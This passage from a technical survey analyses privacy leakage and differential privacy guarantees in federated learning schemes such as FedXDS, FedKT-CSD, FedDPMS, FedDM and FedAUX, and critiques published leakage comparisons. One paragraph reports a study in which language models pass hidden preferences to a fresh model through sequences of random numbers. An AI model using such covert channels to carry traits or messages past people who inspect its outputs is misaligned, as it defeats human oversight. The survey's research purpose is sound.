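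Even a strong guarantee for the noisy images would not cover the other messages clients send. These include each image's exact label and weights trained on raw images without added noise. The section on mathematical guarantees discusses schemes that calibrate noise to synthetic data.

### Masked images in FedXDS

FedXDS replaces the generative network with a mask. Clients first train a model together for a few rounds. Each client then uses an attribution method to score each pixel of its images by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. The client keeps the highest-scoring pixels, sets the others to zero, adds noise, and sends the image with its label. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the best version of FedXDS reached 83.46% accuracy, compared with 82.58% for FedFed and 72.90% for federated averaging in the same experiment. All three used a smaller network than in FedFed's own tests.

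In an inversion test, Hoefler and colleagues trained denoising autoencoders on masked and unmasked images with the same noise. Reconstructions from unmasked images always had the higher SSIM. Deleting the background explains part of this difference, because SSIM covers the whole picture. An attacker who wants to recognise a person may need only the face, and the mask could keep those pixels. Hoefler and colleagues add noise to the pixels a model needs because they accept that these may also be the private ones. Masked images also did better in their membership test, but recall is the only metric reported, as in FedFed's test.

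The best attribution method picks out connected regions that match parts of objects. If clients added noise only to the pixels they keep, the boundary of the zeroed pixels would trace the object's outline. The published algorithm hides this boundary by adding noise to every pixel. However, one of the supplement's calculations counts noise only on the kept pixels.

#### The sensitivity proof

Hoefler and colleagues use metric privacy, a relative of differential privacy in which protection weakens as two images become less alike:

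$$P(\mathcal{M}(x) \in U) \le e^{\epsilon\, d(x,x')}\,P(\mathcal{M}(x') \in U) + \delta.$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary distance between the images and $U$ is any set of outputs. The noise depends on how much masking can increase that distance. According to the proof, masking never increases it, because setting pixels to zero can only bring two images closer.

That is true if both images have the same mask, as in the proof, but FedXDS computes a separate mask for each image. Suppose an image has two pixels, the client keeps only the one with the higher score, and the brighter pixel scores higher. The nearly identical images (0.80, 0.79) and (0.79, 0.80) then become (0.80, 0) and (0, 0.80), which are 80 times as far apart. The factor would be even larger if the two pixel values were closer, so the stated noise does not provide the stated guarantee.

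Even with a corrected proof, the default setting of $\epsilon = 20$ would give little protection. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the factor $e^{\epsilon d}$ stays below 2.7 only for images less than 0.05 apart. For a 32 by 32 colour image, that is about a quarter of one grey level at each pixel. Two unrelated photographs are typically more than 10 apart, which gives an exponent above 200. The guarantee would make it hard to tell a photograph from an almost identical one, but would not hide which person it shows.

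Accuracy was still 80.06% at $\epsilon = 5$, so clients could add more noise. But even at that $\epsilon$, two photographs a distance of 10 apart would have an exponent of 50.

### Images made from noise alone

Virtual Homogeneity Learning avoids these problems by sharing images that do not depend on private data. The server feeds random numbers into an untrained StyleGAN, an image generator, and assigns a label to each kind of pattern it produces. Every client receives the same patterns and trains its network to classify them along with its own images. The client also trains the network to give its images of cats, for example, features similar to those of the patterns labelled "cat". Because all clients use the same patterns, their networks learn to represent each class similarly.

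With ten clients on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of federated averaging from 79.98% to 87.82%. Enlarged random noise, which needs no generator, reached 87.01%. Real photographs from TinyImageNet reached only 84.05%, perhaps because they are harder to tell apart than the patterns.

No attack on the shared images can reveal anything about the clients, whatever the attacker knows, so similarity and membership tests would detect no leakage from them. The clients' weights still carry the usual risks.

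Tang and colleagues contrast this with schemes such as FedMix and XorMixFL, which build images from statistics of raw data and, they say, leave the profiles of the raw images visible. The arithmetic of those schemes supports this claim for digits on a black background and for records that share a pose, but not for an average of 833 unrelated photographs.

Sharing images that don't depend on private data lowers accuracy. In nearly the same setting, FedFed reached 92.34% with ten clients, about 4.5 percentage points more than Virtual Homogeneity Learning, which shares images made from noise. With 100 clients, each holding fewer images, FedFed reached 84.06% and Virtual Homogeneity Learning reached 70.20%, a difference of about 14 points.

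## Mathematical guarantees for shared data, features, statistics and logits

Differential privacy protects a message only if the message carries enough noise, and how much is enough varies enormously between kinds of message.

### The Gaussian mechanism

A client can protect a message by adding independent Gaussian noise to each number in it. The usual formula for the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon},$$

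where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the most that replacing one record can change the message. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise must be 9.69 times the sensitivity.

To limit the sensitivity, clients clip their records by scaling any vector longer than a chosen length $C$ down to length $C$. Two clipped records are then at most $2C$ apart, so a client that sends one record must add noise of $9.69 \times 2C$, or about $19.4C$, to each coordinate. Replacing one record moves the mean of 1,000 clipped records by at most $2C/1000$, so a client that sends this mean must add noise of only about $0.0194C$ to each coordinate.

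If each record has 512 coordinates, the noise vector for the mean has a length of about $0.0194C \times \sqrt{512}$, or $0.44C$. For the single record it is about $440C$, although the record has length at most $C$. The guarantee requires a message about one record to look nearly the same whatever the record is, so the message can reveal almost nothing about it. A mean can still preserve what its records have in common, because no single record contributes much to it.

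A summary can be protected with little noise only if it covers many records and has few coordinates. A FedMix average of 833 CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 pixel values. With pixels between 0 and 1, replacing one image can move the average by up to $\sqrt{3072}/833$, or 0.067, so protecting it requires noise of 0.64 at every pixel, enough to obscure the averaged image. *Differentially Private Decentralized Dataset Synthesis Through Randomized Mixing with Correlated Noise* (2025) builds on a method that mixes records of the same class under differential privacy, and any such method has the same trade-off between batch size and noise.

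The usual formula is proven only for budgets below 1, and at $\epsilon = 10$ it gives slightly too little noise. A newer calibration, the analytic Gaussian mechanism, works for every budget.

### Post-processing and composition

Under the post-processing rule, a recipient cannot weaken the privacy guarantee of a protected message by processing it, as long as the recipient does not use the private data again. For example, a server can draw a million artificial images from protected statistics without any further loss of privacy.

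Each further message computed from the same records adds to the privacy loss. The simplest composition rule adds up the $\epsilon$ values, so 100 rounds at $\epsilon = 0.5$ would give $\epsilon = 50$. This bound is far too loose for Gaussian noise. Sending $k$ messages reveals at most as much as sending one message with $\sqrt{k}$ times less noise, and an exact calculation for the 100 rounds gives an $\epsilon$ of about 4.5. To stay at 0.5, the client would need ten times as much noise in each round. In the example with 1,000 records, the length of the noise would rise from 0.44C to 4.4C.

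Schemes that send statistics once, such as CCVR, therefore have a large advantage over schemes that send them every round. If the statistics never change, a client can also add noise once and resend the same noisy numbers without further privacy loss.

### Sensitivity of each kind of message

The table compares messages when each record's features, or each vector of logits, has a length of at most $C$.

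| Message | Most that one replaced record can change it |
|---|---|
| Features of one record | $2C$ |
| Mean features of $M$ records | $2C/M$ |
| Mean products of features (for a covariance), $M$ records | $2C^2/M$ |
| One client's logits on $Q$ public images | $2C\sqrt{Q}$ |
| Total votes of all clients on $Q$ public images | $\sqrt{2Q}$ |

The limits for means assume that the network computing the features does not depend on the private records. If a client has trained the network on those records, replacing one record changes the network and therefore the features of all the others. The mean could then move by as much as $2C$. In *FedLog* (Yu, Zhang and Poupart, 2024), clients send sums of features for each class, with noise that does not grow with the number of records. But each client computes the features with a network trained on its own data, and the proof counts only the replaced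 record's own contribution.

Logits on public images are the hardest message in the table to protect, even though they seem remote from the private data. Training usually dilutes the influence of a single record, but nobody has a useful limit on how far one record could shift an ordinary neural network's scores, and in the worst case it could shift all of them. For FedMD's 5,000 public images, $\epsilon = 0.5$ would require adding noise of about 1,370C to every score.

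Voting limits how much one record can change the shared output. Each client names one class for every public image, and the recipients see only noisy totals. A record can influence only its own client's votes, and changing a vote lowers one total by 1 and raises another by 1. Over 5,000 images the sensitivity is 100, so each total needs noise of about 970 votes. With 100 images the noise falls to about 137 votes, which is still too much for ten clients but tolerable for several thousand. The same noise also protects a whole client, because the sensitivity stays the same even if all of the client's records change.

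A client can instead train its model with DP-SGD, and the differential privacy guarantee then extends to its logits by post-processing. The noise lowers the model's accuracy, as it did in the DS-FL experiments with noisy training. FedLP perturbs logits without calculating their sensitivity, so it gives no differential privacy guarantee.

### Class statistics in FedKT-CSD

Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, avoid the problem of a privately trained network by using a public autoencoder that never changes. Their scheme, FedKT-CSD, has one round:

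1. Each client encodes every image as 128 numbers and clips the result to a length $R$ of about 34. Hoefler and colleagues derive this limit from the autoencoder's design instead of from private data.
2. For each class, the client adds up the encoded vectors, adds up the products of their entries, and counts the images.
3. The server receives only the totals over all clients, through secure aggregation, and adds noise to the two sums.
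4. It calculates a mean and covariance for each class, draws artificial vectors from the resulting Gaussian distribution, and decodes them into images.

The guarantee protects single records at $\epsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. It treats labels and class counts as public, so it hides which image a client contributed to a class but does not hide that the client contributed one. An extension also adds noise to the class counts.

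A standard network trained only on the artificial images correctly classified 81.0% of EuroSAT's satellite photographs and 62.2% of the pictures in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The best competing one-round method reached 75.8% and 57.2% without a privacy guarantee. The noise reduced accuracy only slightly at this privacy budget, since the same approach without noise reached about 65% on ImageNette. At $\epsilon = 1$, accuracy fell to about 25%, compared with 10% for guessing.

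The number of coordinates in the encoding mattered as much as the privacy budget. Increasing it from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy on ImageNette at $\epsilon = 10$ from 60.8% to 38.8%.

Covariances are much harder to protect than means. The sum of products has a sensitivity of $2R^2$, about 34 times that of the sum of vectors. With 950 images per class, the published calibration adds noise of about 0.07 to each entry of the mean and about 2.2 to each entry of the covariance. If encoded values have a variance of about 1, as the rule for choosing $R$ assumes, the noise in the covariance is larger than the covariance, and the artificial images are useful mostly because of the means.

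Hoefler and colleagues also tested a generator that each party trains with DP-SGD. On EuroSAT, it led to 84.6% accuracy when trained on all the data in one place, but only 31.6% when 20 clients each trained their own. Each client had to hide its records among only its own data, whereas FedKT-CSD hides them among all clients' data.

### Secure aggregation

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its message and the other subtracts. These numbers hide the individual messages but cancel out when the messages are summed.

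Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 10, 20 and 60. Each pair agrees on a secret mask: 5 for clients 1 and 2, −3 for clients 1 and 3, and 8 for clients 2 and 3. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask to its value, and the other subtracts it. Client 1 sends 10 + 5 − 3 = 12, client 2 sends 20 − 5 + 8 = 23, and client 3 sends 60 + 3 − 8 = 55. The messages add up to 90, as the original values do. Real protocols draw the masks from such a wide range that each message looks like a random number. They also split each client's keys among the clients, so that the others can cancel its masks if it loses its connection.

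The sum remains exact. If only one client holds a class, the total for that class is that client's message, and if that client has only one record in the class, the total is that record's encoding. Repeated sums over changing groups of clients can also expose individual clients, as in the overlapping rounds described earlier.

In FedKT-CSD, the server sees these exact totals before adding noise, so clients must trust it to add the noise. The guarantee limits what recipients of the artificial images can learn about private data, but not what a semi-honest server can learn.

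Clients can remove the need for that trust by adding the noise themselves. If each of 100 clients adds noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation, the sum has the full amount, because the variances of independent noise add up. Clients that drop out or collude with the server reduce the protection, so the others have to add somewhat more. Without secure aggregation, the server sees every message separately, so each client must add the full amount, which makes the noise in the sum ten times larger.

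This helps only where the server needs just a sum, as with class statistics and FedMD's consensus. In split learning, the server has to process each record's features, so a sum is not enough.

### Latent means in FedDPMS

*Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings Aided by Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Chen and Vikalo, 2022) introduces FedDPMS, a scheme in which clients help one another with missing classes. Clients first train an autoencoder together. Each client then encodes its records, averages the encodings for each of its most common classes, and adds noise. It decodes each noisy mean into an image and keeps the mean only if its own classifier recognises the class, repeating the process until it has enough. Another client that lacks the class receives the noisy means and decodes them into training images.

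On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, FedDPMS reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for federated averaging and 65.4% for FedMix. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 38.6%, 36.2% and 35.0%, in the same order.

The guarantee is meant to protect single records. Each encoded value lies between 0 and 1, so Chen and Vikalo give the mean of $m$ records a sensitivity of $1/m$. For 100 records, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, they calculate that noise of 0.039 is enough, but their formula gives 0.062. Using a base-10 logarithm and replacing 5/4 with 4/5 gives 0.039.

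The sensitivity of $1/m$ is also too low, because it covers only one coordinate and a record can change all of them. Sending several noisy copies of the same mean weakens the privacy guarantee further, since a recipient can average them. These two errors may matter little in practice, because the experiments used noise above 1 and more than 100 records. With 100 coordinates and 16 copies, those settings would still give an $\epsilon$ of about 1.6 at $\delta = 0.00001$.

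Two other gaps are more serious. First, the client encodes its records with a network it has just trained on them, so the sensitivity could be far above $1/m$. Second, the recognition test uses a classifier trained on the client's private data. Chen and Vikalo checked that the noise in the surviving means had almost the same spread as before selection, but this does not show that the selection reveals nothing. Noise above 1 exceeds the whole range of the encoded values, so much of the useful information may come from choosing which noisy vectors to keep.

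### Synthetic images in FedDM and PRISM-FL

*FedDM* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) protects the distilled images that clients send by applying DP-SGD to the images instead of a network's weights. The images start as random noise, and at each step the client clips the gradient that adjusts them and adds noise to it. The guarantee protects single records on each client, and the privacy loss grows with every step and round. Xiong and colleagues report that FedDM trained a better model than competing methods under the same privacy budget.

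The proof assumes that each private record contributes a separate gradient of limited size. The published algorithm instead clips the average gradient of the whole batch, then adds noise scaled to one record's share of that average. One extreme record could reverse the clipped average, so with a batch of 100, the noise would be at least 100 times too small for the stated guarantee. The software may correctly limit each record's gradient separately.

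Mistakes like these are a reason to run attacks even on schemes with a proof. *DPImageBench* (2025), a comparison of private image generators, recommends empirical testing because it can expose implementation errors.

*FedLAP-DP* (Wang and Kerkouche, 2023) clips each record's gradient separately. Clients adjust artificial images until training a network on them would produce gradients similar to those from private images. Each noisy gradient is used for ten adjustments, and this reuse adds no privacy loss because it is post-processing. The labels are a fixed, balanced set, so the images do not show which classes a client holds. Wang and Kerkouche consider FedDM's guarantee different because working class by class adds privacy risks.

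They tested five clients with two classes each, and the results show what composition costs:

| Dataset | After one round, $\epsilon = 2.79$ | Later, $\epsilon = 10.18$ | No privacy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.7% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 59.9% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.4% | 36.1% | 71.9% |

The version without a guarantee also sent five times as many images, so the difference is not due to noise alone. Federated averaging with the same protection did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, at 17.1% and 31.2%. *Synthetic data shuffling accelerates the convergence of federated learning under data heterogeneity* (2023) reports a more favourable comparison, in which sharing images from a generator trained at $\epsilon = 10$ still improved on ordinary federated averaging.

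In *PRISM-FL*, each client trains a model with DP-SGD, extracts noisy feature statistics, and alters public images until they match those statistics. An earlier method from Soufleri, Saha and Roy (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, started from random noise and matched a trained network's batch-normalisation statistics, much as DeepInversion does. Soufleri reports that PRISM-FL's accuracy was competitive with standard private methods in preliminary experiments with 5 to 50 clients and privacy budgets from 0.2 to 5.

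The stated unit of protection is the client. This is a very demanding requirement when one client produces the message alone, because the images must look nearly the same whatever data that client holds. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, they could shift an observer's odds between any two possible datasets by at most about 22%, apart from the failure probability $\delta$. Almost everything useful in the images would therefore have to come from the public pictures. DP-SGD on one client's data normally protects single records, a much weaker guarantee that leaves far more room for useful images.

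### Certainty scores in FedAUX

When clients' data differ, a simple average of their predictions gives too much weight to clients that have no examples of the class in question. *FedAUX* (Sattler, Korjakow and colleagues, 2021) weights each client's predictions on a public image by a certainty score, which measures how much the image resembles the client's data. These scores are themselves sensitive, because a high score means the client holds similar records.

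The server first trains a feature extractor on public images. Each client then fits a simple linear classifier that separates its own records from a set $D^-$ of public ones. This model is much easier to analyse than a neural network. Its training problem has a single best solution, and a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$, limits how far one record can move that solution:

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\lambda\,(|D_i| + |D^-|)},$$

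where $|D_i|$ is the number of private records. With 1,000 private records, 20,000 public ones and $\lambda = 0.1$, the sensitivity is about 0.001. Public records help here, because they dilute the influence of each private one. The client adds noise to the classifier's weights, and post-processing then covers any number of scores.

The guarantee protects single records, by default at $\epsilon = 0.1$. In a test with $\lambda = 0.01$, Sattler and colleagues found that even $\epsilon = 0.04$ reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 74.6% to 70.8%. Their noise formula divides by the size of the whole public dataset, although the classifier uses only a fifth of it. If this is not a misprint, the noise is up to five times too small, and the true $\epsilon$ would be about 0.5, which is still a strong guarantee.

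But the protection covers only the scores. The predictions come from the clients' full models, which clients send without noise. *FedAUXfdp* (2022) presents a differentially private successor that runs in a single round.

### What a guarantee leaves open

**Facts about the group** stay visible by design. In *CRAD* (2026), clients share the number of records they hold in each class, adding noise only once because the counts never change. At $\epsilon = 1$, a client with 400 pictures of a class would report between about 397 and 403 pictures 95% of the time. The noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.2% to 47.0%.

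**Many records from one person** weaken that person's protection. If a hospital holds 20 scans of a patient, replacing all of them can change a mean 20 times as much as replacing one. A guarantee of $\epsilon = 0.5$ per scan then becomes $\epsilon = 10$ for the patient, with a larger $\delta$. On a phone trained to recognize its owner's face, the mean of 1,000 photographs could satisfy a strict guarantee for each photograph and still serve as a template of the face.

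**Large privacy budgets** permit large leaks. At $\epsilon = 10$, an attacker's confidence that someone's record is in the data could rise from 1% to 99.6%. A scheme may leak far less than its budget allows. Hoefler and colleagues' membership attack on FedKT-CSD scored 0.501, where guessing scores 0.5. At such a budget, though, most of the evidence for privacy comes from the failed attack rather than the mathematical guarantee.

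**Weights sent without noise** leave the scheme as a whole without a guarantee, because privacy budgets add up and an unprotected message has no finite budget. FedDPMS clients send their encoder and classifier weights unprotected in every round, although Chen and Vikalo note that existing methods could protect these too. *CRAD* leaves the protection of its shared model snapshots to future work, and FedFed's theorem does not cover the weights that its clients train on raw images. Clients in FedKT-CSD and FedDM send no weights, so noise on the statistics or images can protect everything they send.

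## Comparisons of leakage across schemes

Some papers tabulate schemes by what clients send but don't attack any of them. Only a few experiments attack several schemes under the same conditions. The broadest covers weights, synthetic images and logits, but some of its scores are assumed rather than measured.

### Tables that sort schemes without measuring them

The FedFed paper (Yang et al.) lists ten schemes, including FedFed, with what clients share in each, whether the scheme protects that information, and whether it has been tested against an attack.

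| Scheme | Shared information, as listed | Protected? | Attack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAug, with shared mean scores | Model output and synthetic information | No | None |
| FedMD | Logits | No | None |
| XorMixFL | Statistics of data | No | None |
| FedDF | Statistics of logits | No | None |
| FedProto | Class prototypes | No | None |
| FedFTG | Synthetic information | No | None |
| CCVR | Statistics of logits | No | Model inversion |
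| Fed-ZDAC | Batch-normalisation features | Yes | None |
| FedAUX | Synthetic information | Yes | None |
| FedFed | Protected partial features | Yes | Model inversion and membership inference |

Several of these labels do not match what clients send. FedDF clients upload their whole models, and the server computes the models' scores on unlabelled or generated images. FedFTG clients also send models, and the server uses them to make the synthetic images. An XorMixFL message encodes two individual images, or blends of a few, so it is hardly a statistic of the data.

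The three schemes marked as protected range from FedAUX, which has a strong privacy guarantee but only for its certainty scores, to FedFed, whose noise is probably too weak to give a meaningful guarantee.

The attack column doesn't reliably rank the schemes by leakage either. CCVR has an entry because its paper includes pictures from an inversion attack, while FedProto has none because its paper does not. This difference reflects what the papers published more than what the messages reveal, since a FedProto prototype is the same kind of class mean that CCVR clients send.

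The FedImpro paper by Tang and colleagues includes a similar table with an extra column showing whether clients share the lower layers of their networks. This column is useful because an attacker can use shared lower layers to test candidate images. The table lists these layers as shared in CCVR and FedImpro and as private in FedMD.

This table has errors too. It lists hidden features as the message in Cronus, although the paper's text gives it as logits. It also marks the lower layers as shared, but Shi and colleagues write that the server in Cronus receives only predictions, never the clients' weights. The FedImpro table also groups Fed-ZDAC with schemes that share the parameters of a data generator, but Fed-ZDAC adjusts each image directly and has no generator.

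A FedMix client sends the mean of its batch, so no experiment is needed to show that it reveals that mean. A claim that logits expose semantic information does need a test, because private records affect the logits only through training. FedImpro's claim that means are safer than single features is based on an inversion attack that worked only on single features.

Even an accurate description of a message, such as "random numbers" in a table, can be misleading about its content. In *Distributed Subliminal Learning*, Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a language model to name cats, pasta and maple as their favourite animal, food and tree. Each copy then continued sequences of random numbers, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on these continuations alone. On average, the share of its answers that named the three favourites was 94.56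 percentage points higher than the original model's.

### An experiment across weights, synthetic images and logits

Shao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison as part of their survey. They simulated ten clients with unevenly distributed classes from CIFAR-10 or SVHN and trained the same small network for 1,000 rounds. The attacker was a semi-honest server.

For model inversion, the server trained an image generator. It used each client's model directly to guide the generator if clients sent weights, and an attack that needs only a model's outputs if they sent logits. The score was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the reconstructed images as a group differ from real images. A lower FID means they are more alike.

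For membership inference, the server trained a classifier on records whose membership it knew, then tested it on 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. The server could query the clients' models even in schemes that share only logits, which gives it more power than a passive FedMD server. Where clients sent weights, it also used gradients and intermediate features.

Shao and colleagues knew of no inversion attack that works from shared synthetic images or mean scores alone, so they assigned scores to those schemes:

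| Schemes | What clients send | Inversion score | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, FedProx, FedPAQ | Weights or weight updates | Measured | Measured |
| FedMix | Weights and averaged images | Measured | Measured |
| FedMD, FedED | Logits on public images | Measured | Measured |
| Dataset condensation, Mixup | Synthetic or blended images | FID of the shared images themselves | Assumed to be chance |
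| FKD | Mean logits for each class | FID of random noise | Assumed to be chance |

FedAvg is federated averaging, and FedProx is a variant that keeps clients' models closer together. FedPAQ rounds each weight update to four bits. FedED resembles FedMD but also trains a model on the server.

Some of the survey's conclusions depend on its assigned scores. Shao and colleagues report that FKD is more robust to attacks than FedMD because clients reveal less, but they never attacked FKD. They gave it the same privacy scores as clients that train alone and send nothing. FKD clients average their model's outputs over their private records of each class, so a client with only one record of a class sends the model's exact output for that record. Membership inference would be an obvious attack to try.

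They also conclude that sharing synthetic data carries a high risk of leakage. Since they set membership inference to chance level, this conclusion can only come from FID, which they compute on the shared images as if an attacker had reconstructed them. But a low FID shows only that the images resemble the dataset overall, so condensed images could have a low FID without resembling any one record. A set of noisy images that includes an exact copy of a record could still have a high FID.

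The paper attributes FedMix's relatively high leakage to the averaged images that clients also share. But the attacks it describes use only models, features and gradients. If the server ignored the averages, the extra leakage must have come through the weights, perhaps because FedMix trains a more accurate model. Subtracting overlapping averages from each other would have tested whether the averages themselves leak private data.

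### Accuracy and leakage rise together

Shao and colleagues published exact figures for four of the schemes, apparently on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the results when clients randomly cropped their images during training, a common way to reduce memorisation.

| Scheme | Accuracy | Membership inference | FID | Accuracy with cropping | Membership inference with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
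| FedAvg | 66.81% | 65.50% | 238 | 73.15% | 53.45% |
| FedPAQ | 58.82% | 57.13% | 279 | 61.25% | 51.27% |
| FedMD | 47.51% | 51.75% | 362 | 48.66% | 50.49% |
| FedED | 43.35% | 50.80% | 355 | 42.98% | 50.14% |

Without cropping, membership inference was clearly more successful against the schemes that share weights. Shao and colleagues conclude that sharing logits gives much stronger privacy because the server has no access to the weights. But the schemes that leaked less were also less accurate, so they may have leaked less because their models had learned less from the training data.

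FedPAQ and FedMD can be compared at nearly equal accuracy. When FedPAQ clients added noise to their training images, accuracy fell to 47.31% and the membership inference score fell to 52.02%. FedMD without this noise had an accuracy of 47.51% and a membership inference score of 51.75%. With 10,000 test records, chance alone moves the score by about half a percentage point, so the two schemes leaked about equally by this measure. The comparison is imperfect because noisy training images also reduce memorisation, but it shows that the advantage of logits could depend heavily on how clients train.

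Cropping affected leakage about as much as the choice of message did. It lowered the membership inference attack's score against FedAvg by 12 percentage points and made the model more accurate. FedPAQ with cropping was 14 points more accurate than FedMD without cropping, and the attack scored no higher against FedPAQ. When clients used cropping in both schemes, the attack still scored lower against FedMD, but by less than one point.

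The inversion scores are harder to interpret. Good image generators reach an FID below 10 on CIFAR-10, so scores of 238 to 362 all indicate poor images. When clients trained with clipped gradients and noise, FID rose for FedAvg and FedED but fell for FedPAQ and FedMD, as if the noise had helped the attacker. Shao and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides individual records but not necessarily what a class looks like. The changes in FID might also be random variation between runs.

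That noise was only 1% of the clipping limit. A single training step on a record would already give an $\epsilon$ of several thousand, so the formal guarantee is meaningless. Yet membership inference against FedAvg fell from 65.50% to 52.11%, much as tiny amounts of noise stopped most of the attack on DS-FL.

### Comparisons between closely related messages

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly compared variants of one kind of message. Shi and colleagues' membership attack, for example, identified fewer members in FedMD than in Cronus or DS-FL.

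The three schemes' results likely differ because FedMD clients first train on the public data until their models stop improving. This probably makes the models less dependent on the clients' private records. The schemes also combine clients' scores differently, but that cannot explain the results, which come from first-round scores that clients sent before receiving any combined ones.

Wu and colleagues' inversion attack failed on every kind of feature and prototype they tried, and Hoefler and colleagues reported only recall in their membership test of FedXDS, so neither experiment gives a reliable ranking of leakage. None of these experiments compares features with logits, or either with averaged images.

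### Why scores from separate papers do not line up

Four groups of researchers have attacked FedMD or close relatives of it, and their results could support almost any verdict on sharing logits.

| Test | What the server has | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Some known members, and queries to the client's model | Correct membership guesses, with 50% for chance | 51.75% |
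| Shi and colleagues | The client's score for the target record | Members found at 1% false alarms | 20.94% |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Blurred public photographs of the same people | People whose reconstructed portrait matches | 74.5% |
| Wan and colleagues | Unrelated public images | Accuracy of a copied model, compared with 53.57% for the original | 53.78% |

The first two results can be compared as accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. An attack that finds 20.94% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members is right about 60% of the time. In Shi and colleagues' test with very uneven classes, which is closer to Shao and colleagues' setting, accuracy is about 54%. Both figures exceed Shao and colleagues' 51.75%, although the scheme and private dataset have the same names in both experiments. The experiments differ in the public images, the networks, and how the attacker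 uses the scores.

The other two results cannot be converted this way, because neither a matching portrait nor an accurate copy of a model shows whether a particular record was in the training data.

Papers also compare schemes of very different accuracy. When Fenoglio and colleagues trained several schemes with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, FedMD reached 40.25% accuracy, FedGen reached 66.39%, and their own scheme, in which clients send logits for random images, reached 56.31%. A comparison of leakage between these models would partly measure how much each had learned. Accuracy figures can also describe different kinds of model, since the FedImpro table lists FedMD as a way to personalise each client's model and CCVR as a way to improve one global model.

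Leakage is also hard to compare because clients in many schemes send weights as well. An attack on CCVR's statistics alone cannot be compared with an attack on everything a FedMD client sends. *PROTEAN* is one of the few papers to test an attacker who had both a model and its prototypes. It also compared each reconstruction's error with that of a random guess, which at least shows whether the attacker learned anything.

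Schemes that send no weights may still be vulnerable to attacks that need weights. A server that copies a client's model from its logits has full access to the copy, although Shao and colleagues call such schemes "immune" to attacks that require full access to a model. The risk may be greater in Fenoglio and colleagues' scheme because all clients start each round from the same model. They show that, near this model, logits for random images can reveal the clients' average weight update, at least in the directions that affect those logits. A server could apply the same method to one client's logits and then try gradient inversion on the estimated update. Fenoglio and colleagues state that their scheme offers no privacy guarantee.

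### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would test every scheme on the same private records, divided among clients in the same way. The attacker would have the same auxiliary data, knowledge and computing time in each test, but not the same attack program. For example, an attack designed for features will fail on XOR-encoded images even if simple arithmetic would recover the originals. Each scheme needs an attack adapted to its messages by someone who wants the attack to succeed.

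Schemes should also be compared at equal accuracy. Researchers could vary the number of rounds, the amount of noise or the size of the messages, and plot leakage against accuracy for each scheme. If FedMD cannot reach the accuracy of federated averaging, the two could still be compared at accuracies that both reach. Defences that work with any scheme, such as random cropping, should be used in all the schemes compared or in none.

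The attacker should use everything that client $k$ sends in all $T$ rounds, including weights, counts and labels. If $V_k$ is this whole collection, the leakage about a record $x$ can be defined as

$$L(x) = P(A(V_k, x) = 1 \mid x \in D_k) - P(A(V_k, x) = 1 \mid x \notin D_k),$$

where $D_k$ is the client's dataset and $A$ is an attack that outputs 1 when it decides that $x$ is a member. Guessing gives zero, and an attack that is always right gives one.

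The number of rounds matters because an attacker can combine weak evidence from each one. Suppose a membership attack produces normally distributed scores, and members score 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. The attacker would then guess correctly 54% of the time from one round, and 84% of the time by averaging independent scores from 100 rounds. The real increase would be smaller because successive messages from one client are not independent, but testing only a single round could still make a scheme with frequent messages, such as FedImpro, look much safer than it is.

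The results should also show the most exposed records, which an average can hide. An attack that identifies one member in 50 with certainty and guesses about everyone else scores 50.5%, almost exactly the score for FedMD with cropping. Unusual records and records that are alone in their class on a client are likely to be among the most exposed.

Measuring $L(x)$ for a single record takes a lot of compute because researchers need to repeat the whole training process with and without that record. With 100 runs of each kind, the estimate for one record can have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If researchers test thousands of records and report the highest value, that value will be partly due to luck, so they should repeat the test on the records with the highest values, using new training runs.

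A comparison based only on membership inference would miss some harms. For instance, CCVR clients reveal exact class counts, while a FedMD server has to estimate class proportions from biased scores. The comparison would also need separate results for label counts, attributes and reconstructed images, and one scheme may well be safer on one measure and worse on another.

None of these comparisons involved a deployed system. Tang and colleagues, for example, trained their simulated clients one after another on a single graphics card, without sending messages over a network. Deployment could make the attacks harder if secure aggregation hides individual messages, or easier if clients keep adding records and sending new averages.
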